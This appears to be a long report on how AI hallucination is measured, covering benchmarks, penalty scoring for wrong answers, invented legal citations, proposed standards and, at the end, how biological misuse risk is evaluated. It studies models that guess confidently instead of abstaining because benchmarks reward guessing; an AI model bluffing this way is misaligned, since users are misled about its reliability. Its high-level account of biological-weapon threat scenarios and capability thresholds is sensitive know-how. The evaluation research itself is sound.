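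Other current models abstain far more readily. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that can store little factual knowledge, has the third lowest, at 8 per cent. Its rate is low because it declines, or only partly answers, at least nine in ten of the questions it fails to get right. So a low hallucination rate by itself doesn't make a model useful.

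### Answers checked against a supplied text

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model keeps to the information in a given document. It has 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The examples cover fields such as medicine, law and finance, and exclude tasks that need creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes a benchmark in which each example contains a request that calls for a long answer and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Judge models assess each response in two rounds. They first disqualify any response that does not do what the user asked, because a model could otherwise score well by writing one sentence that is easy to support. They then check whether the document supports the whole response, and a single unsupported claim is enough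 to fail it. The final score combines the verdicts of several judges, originally one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias.

Early in the benchmark's life, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6 per cent. By December 2025 the best score had fallen to 74.2 per cent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0. Google had switched to better judges in between, so the drop does not mean that models had got worse. A score is therefore close to useless without the version of the test and the names of its judges.

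Some 2026 tests apply the same check to professional work. One, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives AI agents 120 private legal tasks. Three judges compare each finished document with the source files, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the document meets every other criterion. A medical test in the same collection consists of questions about long patient records. An answer passes if most of the judges find it complete and find no claim that contradicts the record. This is weaker than requiring the record to support every claim, so an answer could pass with an invented allergy that the record neither mentions nor rules out.

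### Long answers split into claims

Another kind of test checks each claim separately, because failing a whole page for one error, though sensible for a legal brief, hides the difference between one mistake and 20. Min and colleagues introduced one such test, FActScore, in 2023. A model writes a long text, such as a biography. Software then splits the text into statements that each contain one fact, and a person or another model checks each statement against a reference source. The score is the share of statements that the source supports.

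If a biography contains 20 claims and the source supports 17, its precision is 85 per cent. A biography consisting of one correct claim would score 100 per cent. Wei, Yang and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that precision be combined with recall, the number of supported facts as a share of a target set by the tester. If the target is 34, the long biography has a recall of 50 per cent (17 of 34). The harmonic mean of its precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low, is 63 per cent. The one-claim biography has perfect precision but a recall of 3 per cent, so its harmonic mean is about 6 per cent.

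The image test in Google's suite uses a related method. Cheng and colleagues had people write a list of facts for each question and mark some as essential. To pass, a response must cover the essential facts and not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour for the artist's signature. None of these scoring rules depends on whether a mistake would harm anyone.

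Counting claims resembles how people use chatbots more closely than the other two designs do, but it is the most expensive and has more steps that can go wrong. The software may split a sentence badly or lose its context, and the reference source may not cover a true claim.

### Why models guess

A September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, most of them researchers at OpenAI, attributes hallucination to how models learn and how developers score them.

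Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if every document were true. Their proof links generating text to the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones.

Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half false ones picked at random. Use the model to sort them, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the sorting goes badly, the model must also generate errors, for one of two reasons. It may give high probability to false statements, in which case it will produce them. Or it may give low probability to many true statements. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated, which here means that the model puts about as much total probability on its low-probability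 statements as the real distribution does. Because false statements greatly outnumber true ones, most of that probability falls on falsehoods. The result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle correction term is tiny. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so the model cannot tell whether a date is correct for a birthday it has never seen.

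This predicts that, for arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, apart from small corrections. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen.

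Not every hallucination fits this account. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version published in *Nature*, suggests that this may be because neural networks store such references less reliably than a database does. It similarly attributes mistakes in counting letters to the fact that models process text as tokens rather than individual letters.

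Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers could teach models to abstain during the further training that follows pretraining.

The second part of the argument is that the usual scores discourage models from admitting ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess can never lower the expected score. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point that it would not get by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rate that response below a passable answer that contains errors.

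OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on the SimpleQA benchmark. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 per cent. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 per cent. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place o4-mini higher.

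The evidence is stronger for the claim about pretraining than for the claim about scoring. The pretraining result is a theorem, and Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also show that models can score higher on popular benchmarks by guessing than by declining to answer. They did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often it hallucinated, so the size of scoring's effect on hallucination is unknown.

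### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. With this penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer's probability of being right is greater than t.

Suppose the model's chance of being right is p. If it answers, its expected score is:

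p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if this is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, with t = 0.75 it is 3, and with t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

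Take two models that each face 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong | 40 | 6 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 54% |
| Score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | +20 | +48 |
| Score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −60 | +36 |
| Score at t = 0.9 (penalty 9) | −300 | 0 |

Model A has higher accuracy, but at t = 0.75 it scores 60 − (40 × 3) = −60, while B scores 54 − (6 × 3) = +36. At t = 0.9, B scores zero because 90 per cent of the answers it gives are right.

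A scores higher than B only if t is below 0.15. Suppose that both models know the same things and A guesses where B abstains. A then gets 6 of those 40 extra questions right, or 15 per cent, so guessing helps only below that threshold. Very few users would accept guesses that are wrong 85 per cent of the time.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. AA-Omniscience's net score uses the same rule with t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric", and that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt this approach. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains, rather than having to guess how much caution the tester wants.

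A February 2026 test used SimpleQA to evaluate four models, each with and without a simple safeguard. The safeguard generates two answers, asks the same model whether they agree, and abstains if they do not. Each table cell shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, penalty not mentioned | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
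| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models and improved their scores when the penalty was applied, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

This supports having a penalty more than it supports telling models about it, because the safeguard also raised every model's score when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it. For the open-rubric test with no penalty, they also changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining. A smaller result is better evidence for open rubrics. GPT-5-mini normally abstained on 63 per cent of the questions and had lower accuracy than o4-mini. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5 per cent and had slightly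 higher accuracy, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2.

### Where the measurements break

All of these scores depend on the answer key being right. Some of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, which is one reason for *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned set of 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. Errors in the key can lower a model's score more when wrong answers are penalised. If 2 per cent of the keys are wrong, a flawless model scores 98 out of 100 on accuracy, but only 92 with a penalty of 3 and 80 with a penalty of 9. A test with a strict threshold therefore needs a much more accurate answer key than a test of plain accuracy.

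AI judges make mistakes too, and few benchmarks include a measured error rate for them. Cheng and colleagues measured it for their image test by having people check responses sentence by sentence. The judge found 78 per cent of the contradictions that people found, and people confirmed only 63 per cent of those it reported. Short factual answers are easier to mark, but the judge's instructions can be faulty. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues published require a match to the last significant figure, but include an example that accepts a height of 1.75 metres where the answer key gives 1.73. Kalai and colleagues note that judges also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which rewards bluffing.

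Replacing the judge can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for AA-Omniscience and two other tests, and also updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. Changes of this size hardly matter for a ranking, but they could matter for a product that scores just below a legal limit.

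The questions may also have been in a model's training data. SimpleQA is entirely public, so a high score could reflect memorised answers. Testers usually guard against this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the two sets. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, the scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so memorising the public questions does not seem to have helped. However, even private questions may not stay private, since the tester has to send them to a developer's servers to get an answer.

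The hardest problem is that test questions differ from the questions people ask. Test writers choose hard questions because easy ones do not separate good models from bad. Google's memory test, for example, kept only questions that were challenging for a group of open models. Fable 5.2's 12 per cent rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience is therefore not an estimate of how often it misleads its users. The true rate could well be much lower, though for some users it could be higher. The questions are all in English and many of the sources are American or British, so the results may not carry over to a user asking about Kenyan law in Swahili.

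Real products can often search the web as well, which changes the number and type of errors. *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* (2025), in the Columbia Journalism Review, criticizes AI companies' tests for not measuring what matters in a newsroom.

A newer problem is that some models refuse questions that look dangerous, and a scoring rule may treat these safety refusals as admissions of ignorance. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions when another Claude model answered the ones it refused, but 56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Under a rule that penalises wrong answers, refusals would instead inflate the score, since a refusal loses no points and might replace a wrong answer. Testers need to record safety refusals separately. They should also say when a second model supplied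 some of the answers, as it can in the Fable 5.2 results above, which are labelled "Default Fallback".

### Objections to the penalty rule

No single penalty suits every question, because a made-up meaning for an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues agree, and regard this as a reason to state the threshold t openly. Even an arbitrary threshold is fair to developers if the model is given it, and testing at several thresholds shows whether the model adapts. A hospital still has to decide which threshold is right for its patients, which the formula doesn't determine.

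The rule can also give a useless model a good score. A model that refused every question would have scored zero on the original AA-Omniscience and come fourth out of 36. In the SimpleQA experiment, it would have beaten all four models at penalties of 3 and 9, unless they used the safeguard. Jackson and colleagues reply that no real model behaved this way, as even the most cautious one attempted 42 per cent of the questions. They suggest a penalty of half a point as a possible fix, which amounts to lowering t to one third. But if wrong answers are as harmful as the higher penalties imply, refusing every question is better than answering badly, and the ranking is correct. It is sensible to report accuracy and the share of questions attempted next to the penalised score, so that readers can see whether a model scored well by refusing to answer.

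More worryingly, models may learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions a penalty, and people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use, and that they could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. This seems a good reason to run both kinds of test, since a model that abstains properly at t = 0.9 when told to may still guess confidently when a patient asks about a drug dose.

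Sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained is also crude. A date that is off by one day counts the same as a date that is off by a century, and a reply such as "probably 1987, but check" doesn't fit well into any of the categories. Under the AA-Omniscience instructions, a reply that admits ignorance and then offers two possible names, one of them correct, counts as not attempted, though a reader might have found it quite helpful. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that three categories are still better than two.

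OpenAI argues that a model will always need to abstain sometimes, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of a private person who never published it. This is its response to people who expect hallucination to disappear as models learn more and search better. The AA-Omniscience results fit OpenAI's view so far, since the leading model's accuracy has more than doubled while its tendency to give a false answer when it lacks the right one has not improved.

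Mainstream scoring has started to change. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its main index of model ability, with a weight of 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for a low hallucination rate. This differs from the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, and it can lower a model's score when the model answers more questions correctly. For example, a model might give 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones and abstain 9 times, which is roughly Fable 5.2's result. If it instead answered one of those nine correctly, its accuracy would rise to 80 per cent. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. The index would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for the hallucination rate, so the overall score would fall by 0.04 points. Subtracting a fixed penalty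 for each wrong answer avoids this, since a new right answer then always adds a point.

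## Turning hallucination tests into requirements

Unlike a benchmark, which compares models, a requirement applies to a product used for a particular purpose. To set one, a standards body needs to know what harm wrong answers can cause in that use. Law is among the best-documented examples, because judges often describe the false citations they find.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, such as citations of cases that do not exist. It contained 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British count, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination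 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. The penalties can be large. In March 2026, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that the decline is largely due to better models and tools, and that hallucinations are not a major problem in the courts.

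Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 cases on 19 October, of which 1,264 were from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added about a quarter of the older cases after the end of 2025. The figures for recent quarters could grow in the same way.

The evidence that models have improved is also mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25 per cent for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models released since then may do better.

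A count of cases doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. PhantomDocket, a benchmark by Arifov and colleagues, helps estimate that number. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* announced it on 19 November 2026. The benchmark tests software that detects AI-written text, so it doesn't provide a hallucination rate for any model. It combines filings from Charlotin's database, which almost certainly involved AI, with controls. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the researchers used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations.

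Detectors needed this calibration because one flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. After calibration, the researchers estimated that the share of complaints there with signs of AI drafting had risen from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among people representing themselves, it rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent. If AI use is growing this fast elsewhere, the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing is probably falling faster than the number of cases.

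Software that only checks whether a cited case exists would miss many errors. In 933 of the 2,203 cases that Demir counted, someone cited a real authority for a claim that it does not support.

Courts and bar associations have mostly responded with rules for the people who file documents. The State Bar of California, for example, has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A technical standard could add duties for the company that makes the tool and the firm that installs it.

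### What a standard could require

The table gives seven requirements that a standard could set for a research assistant that answers lawyers' questions by citing US court decisions. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Requirement | Example for the research assistant | Who would meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared use | Finding federal appeal decisions for lawyers, not advising the public | Developer |
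| Maximum error rate | No more than 2 wrong citations per 100 questions | Developer |
| Minimum share answered | Answers to at least 60 of every 100 questions | Developer |
| Abstention rule | If no decision supports the claim, the assistant reports this and does not cite the nearest one | Developer |
| Traceable citations | Each legal claim links to the passage that supports it | Developer |
| Human review | A lawyer reads each cited passage before filing | Law firm |
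| Monitoring after release | Monthly checks of a sample of real answers, and a new test after major changes | Both |

The declared use determines which questions belong in the test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for AI agents, makes a similar point in its *Response to Consultation*. This was a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC recommends that financial firms record the intended, restricted and prohibited uses of a high-risk system, together with the criteria for passing its tests. It also argues that testing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether the finished system has adequate controls, which is true of the research assistant as well.

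A standard that sets a maximum error rate must define what counts as an error. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose that a legal authority cited by an AI system should exist, apply in the relevant jurisdiction, be current, have the legal status the system gives it, and support the claim. For example, a dissenting judge's opinion may be real and on topic, but a lawyer cannot cite it as the court's ruling.

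Taranukhin and Shwartz also allow responses other than answering or abstaining. A system could narrow its claim, ask for a missing fact, warn the user or correct a false premise in the question. The standard would have to classify each of these responses. Otherwise, a developer could count a vague warning as an answer when reporting the share of questions answered, and as an abstention when reporting errors.

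Human review is the easiest requirement to write down and probably the least reliable. Lawyers already have a duty to read what they cite, but Liu and colleagues list several cases in which lawyers who hadn't checked blamed a lack of time. A standard should therefore allow a higher error rate for human-reviewed answers only if the developer has first shown that reviewers catch the errors in practice. Links to the exact source passage would make each check quicker.

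Monitoring matters because a product may change within six months of passing the test. AIUC suggests reassessing a system after changes to the model, its instructions, the sources it searches or the customers it serves. In legal research, the sources can become wrong even if nobody changes the software, because courts overrule earlier decisions.

### Fewer errors or fewer answers

Tightening the limit on errors makes the limit on unanswered questions harder to meet, and vice versa. Demir measured this trade-off with CaseHOLD, a set of questions taken from US court opinions. Each question is a passage that cites a case, with the description of what that case decided (its "holding") removed. The model has to choose the right holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was right, and made it correct in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the right holding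 with a similar one from another case.

A requirement based on accuracy alone would not distinguish between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Perplexity's pplx-decider, which scored 88.2 and 88.1 per cent on the original questions. But when no holding was right, Gemini still chose one 37.8 per cent of the time, while pplx-decider did so 56.5 per cent of the time.

The most cautious model, TypeSafe's Jev, made this mistake 30.1 per cent of the time. But it also abstained on 26.2 per cent of the questions that did have a right answer, while none of the six ordinary language models abstained on more than 8 per cent of them.

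Demir then tried combining models. In one arrangement, the system accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one, and otherwise sends the question to a person. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions. An "unnecessary check" is a question sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options. An outcome also counts as correct if no holding was right and the system chose none or sent the question to a person.

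| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini alone | Gemini with agreement check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong citations | 184 | 94 |
| Unnecessary checks | 30 | 127 |
| Correct outcomes | 785 | 780 |
| Cost if a wrong citation is as bad as 1 unnecessary check | 214 | 221 |
| Cost if it is as bad as 5 | 950 | 597 |
| Cost if it is as bad as 10 | 1,870 | 1,067 |

Each arrangement can be scored as k × wrong citations + unnecessary checks, where k is the number of unnecessary checks that would be as bad as one wrong citation, and a lower score is better. The two scores are equal when 184k + 30 = 94k + 127, which gives a k of about 1.08, so the agreement check is worth having if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary check. It adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running Gemini.

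Even so, 94 wrong citations per 1,000 is nearly five times the illustrative limit of 2 in 100. When k was 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2 per cent or less. That would roughly meet the error limit but fail the requirement to answer 60 questions in 100. A standards body that picked both numbers without testing them could easily write a standard that no product meets. But if it set no minimum for the share of questions answered, an assistant that declined every question would pass.

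These error rates don't predict how real products will perform, because Demir deliberately made almost a third of the questions unanswerable and ran mostly cheap models at low reasoning settings. Stronger models would probably do better. Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research, so the values of 5 and 10 are guesses about how much lawyers mind errors.

### Tools for meeting the limits

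The first tool is retrieval. The product searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model before it answers. This makes traceable citations possible, but they can still be wrong. In a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which Demir summarises, commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. An earlier study by Dahl and colleagues found a rate of at least 58 per cent for general-purpose models. Retrieval probably explains some of the difference, but the studies were separate and both tested models that are now old.

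A second piece of software can check each citation after the model has written its answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on excerpts from real legal briefs into which they had inserted errors, along with some case summaries written by language models. GPT-5 found 58.2 per cent of the errors without tools. When it could search the web and a legal database, it found 84.4 per cent, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8 per cent of the errors, but 76.1 per cent of the passages it flagged were wrong.

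About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error. In an ordinary brief the share should be much lower, so a higher proportion of the alarms would be false. Lawyers who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

Detection also depends on the kind of error. With its tools, GPT-5 found 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page numbers. Page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases. Of 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, GPT-5 flagged a quarter as false and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A standard that requires citation checking would therefore need to specify what the checker can search. This would be easier in Canada, where a free public database covers all the country's courts, than in the United States. *How to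 Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation behind CourtListener.

Comparing several answers from the same model needs no database. A model that invents an answer will often invent a different one next time. Farquhar and colleagues used this in a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. Their software asks a question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely they are spread:

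semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the result is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A developer can make the product abstain whenever the result is above a chosen value.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that did not group answers by meaning. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues later tried on SimpleQA is similar but needs less computation.

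All such methods can miss errors that a model makes consistently. If it learned a false date in training, it may give that date ten times out of ten. Asking a different model, as in Demir's agreement check, helps only if the two make different mistakes. In one of Demir's examples, all six language models chose the same wrong holding.

Calibrated confidence is the remaining tool. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives 80 per cent confidence are right. The deployer can choose the confidence below which the product abstains, and a law firm could set it higher than a student would. The four decision models that Demir tested, including Jev and pplx-decider, return a probability for each option instead of writing text. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, their probabilities scored between 0.73 and 0.89 at separating questions with a correct holding from questions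 without one.

Good calibration takes fairly little computing time. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that a law firm could run on its own computers, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card and reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.504 to 0.025. But the model was still only 63.8 per cent accurate. Because a well-calibrated model can still be wrong very often, a calibration requirement cannot replace an error limit. Demir also cites research in which the calibration of decision models changed with the wording of the question, so a test for the research assistant should phrase questions as lawyers would.

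### AIUC-1 and the public frameworks

At least one standard, AIUC-1, already makes certification depend on hallucination tests. AIUC first released it in 2025, and it applies to AI agents and other products built on language models. Control D001 prescribes technical safeguards, such as citations that the user can see and filters that check whether sources support an answer. Control D002 requires outside testing at least every three months for products that generate text or speech, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. Companies must keep records of the test results and of the assessors' qualifications and independence.

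*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compared AIUC-1 in July 2026 with three other documents, including STAR for AI, a certification scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

| | Treatment of hallucination | Pass mark for reliability tests | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC-1 | Dedicated controls with specific safeguards | Yes | Every three months |
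| NIST's framework, with its generative AI profile | Named as a risk, with recommended measures | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | No dedicated control, but a general one for invalid outputs | No | Unknown |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not mentioned; general control on verification and validation | No | Probably about every five years |

AIUC has an interest in this comparison. The report's lead author works for the company, and a footnote discloses that three of the authors do, although the author list shows four with that affiliation. The footnote adds that they applied the same criteria to the published texts of all four documents, and that the other co-authors take no position on AIUC-1's merits. The report describes the NIST and ISO documents accurately on hallucination, but its choice of criteria favours AIUC-1, since a standard written for AI agents will look more detailed than one for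 every kind of AI system. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others, and that its frequent revisions make it "something of a moving target".

The comparison is between texts, so it does not establish that certified products hallucinate less. An evaluator, preferably one AIUC does not pay, would have to test certified and uncertified products on the same questions to find out.

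Selling insurance could make AIUC's standard stricter or weaker. An insurer that pays for its customers' mistakes has a reason to demand good tests, and Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with electrical fires. But a company that sells certificates also has a reason to let customers pass, and an insurer's incentive to demand good tests disappears for losses its policy does not cover. Some policies cover hallucinations, but Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, including hallucinations. They add that without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's set-up caused a false answer.

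### One limit or many

Bisconti and Galisai would leave the numbers to sector standards because no single error limit suits every use, but a fair objection is that needs also vary within a sector. Demir contrasts a firm filing an appeal with a person drafting a first motion without a lawyer, and argues that the user should choose how cautious the tool is. To inform that choice, the vendor would publish how often the tool gives a citation when no authority fits and how often it refuses when a suitable one exists. AIUC similarly wants each financial institution, rather than the assessor, to decide whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable.

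This works well for a large law firm, which can read an error report and pay for a better database, but badly for people representing themselves. According to Hicks, these people account for most of the court decisions about fabricated material. They often cannot afford commercial legal databases, and some do not know that AI can invent a case. A choice of settings gives them little protection, and a fixed limit would help them more.

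Such a limit is also feasible in law, at least for some errors. Software can usually check whether a cited case exists by looking it up. In tests by Liu and colleagues, all but the weakest of the five models running on their checking system found more than 80 per cent of the invented cases. Checking whether a real case supports a claim is harder, and competent lawyers sometimes disagree about it. A standard for legal AI could therefore set a limit close to zero for invented cases. For misdescribed cases, it could require developers only to measure and publish the rate until the checking tools improve.

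The main problem with setting limits by use is that developers declare the use. A company could avoid the legal limit by selling a general chatbot and stating in its terms that it is not for legal work, but people would still use it for that. Liu and colleagues tested eight ChatGPT models, all defaults in the free version, which many people without lawyers probably used. A standard could close this gap by covering uses that the developer can reasonably foresee, as product safety rules often do. The developer could then design the chatbot to detect requests for court filings and either meet the legal limit or supply no citations.

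Any numerical limit will also go out of date quickly. A limit that looked demanding for 2024 models might be trivial for 2027 models, while ISO may take five years to revise a standard. One solution is to put the test method in the standard and the limits in a separate document that the sector's regulator or professional body can update every year.

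## How biological misuse risk is measured

Developers and researchers infer the risk of biological misuse from tests of what a model can do, or what people can do with it, because they cannot collect a sample of biological attacks. The inference takes several steps, and some have much better evidence than others.

### From a test score to a risk estimate

Measuring biological misuse risk starts with a threat scenario, which describes who the attacker is, what they already know and what they are trying to do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, Forum members' safety frameworks typically share a scenario in which people with little scientific training use a model to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon.

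Evaluators then work out which abilities those people lack that a model might supply. They can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they choose a proxy, a safer task that requires similar abilities. They compare the results with a human baseline, such as the scores of experts or of novices who have only a search engine. Finally, they judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

An attacker without training would probably struggle to work out why an experiment had failed. Evaluators use written questions about failed experiments as a proxy for this skill, and the average score of professional virologists, about 22 per cent, as the baseline. A model that scores 58 per cent is clearly better than the virologists at answering these questions. To conclude that the model makes the world more dangerous, an evaluator must also assume that the skill carries over to a laboratory, that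 a novice would know what to ask, and that the novice could get the materials. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Stephen Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real risk.

The last step, estimating the chance of an attack from human ability, relies almost entirely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to quantify this step. Forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, so they evidently did not expect risk to rise in proportion to ability.

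The Frontier Model Forum classifies biological evaluations by method and by subject. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming (in which people probe a model as an adversary would) and controlled studies that compare people with and without a model. The subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge and the automation of laboratory processes. The Forum divides hazardous knowledge by stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release. Classifying evaluations this way makes gaps easier to spot, for example when a developer has five tests of knowledge but none on acquiring materials. Of the 18 public evaluations that the Forum listed in December 2024, 12 used benchmarks and six included a controlled study.

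Evaluators usually test a model before its developer adds safeguards, because refusals would make it look less capable than it is.

### Two developers' thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds, which cover both chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's definitions below come from its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that Anthropic published with the model. OpenAI's come from the Forum's May 2025 compilation.

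| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons with catastrophic potential | CB-2: the model can replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |

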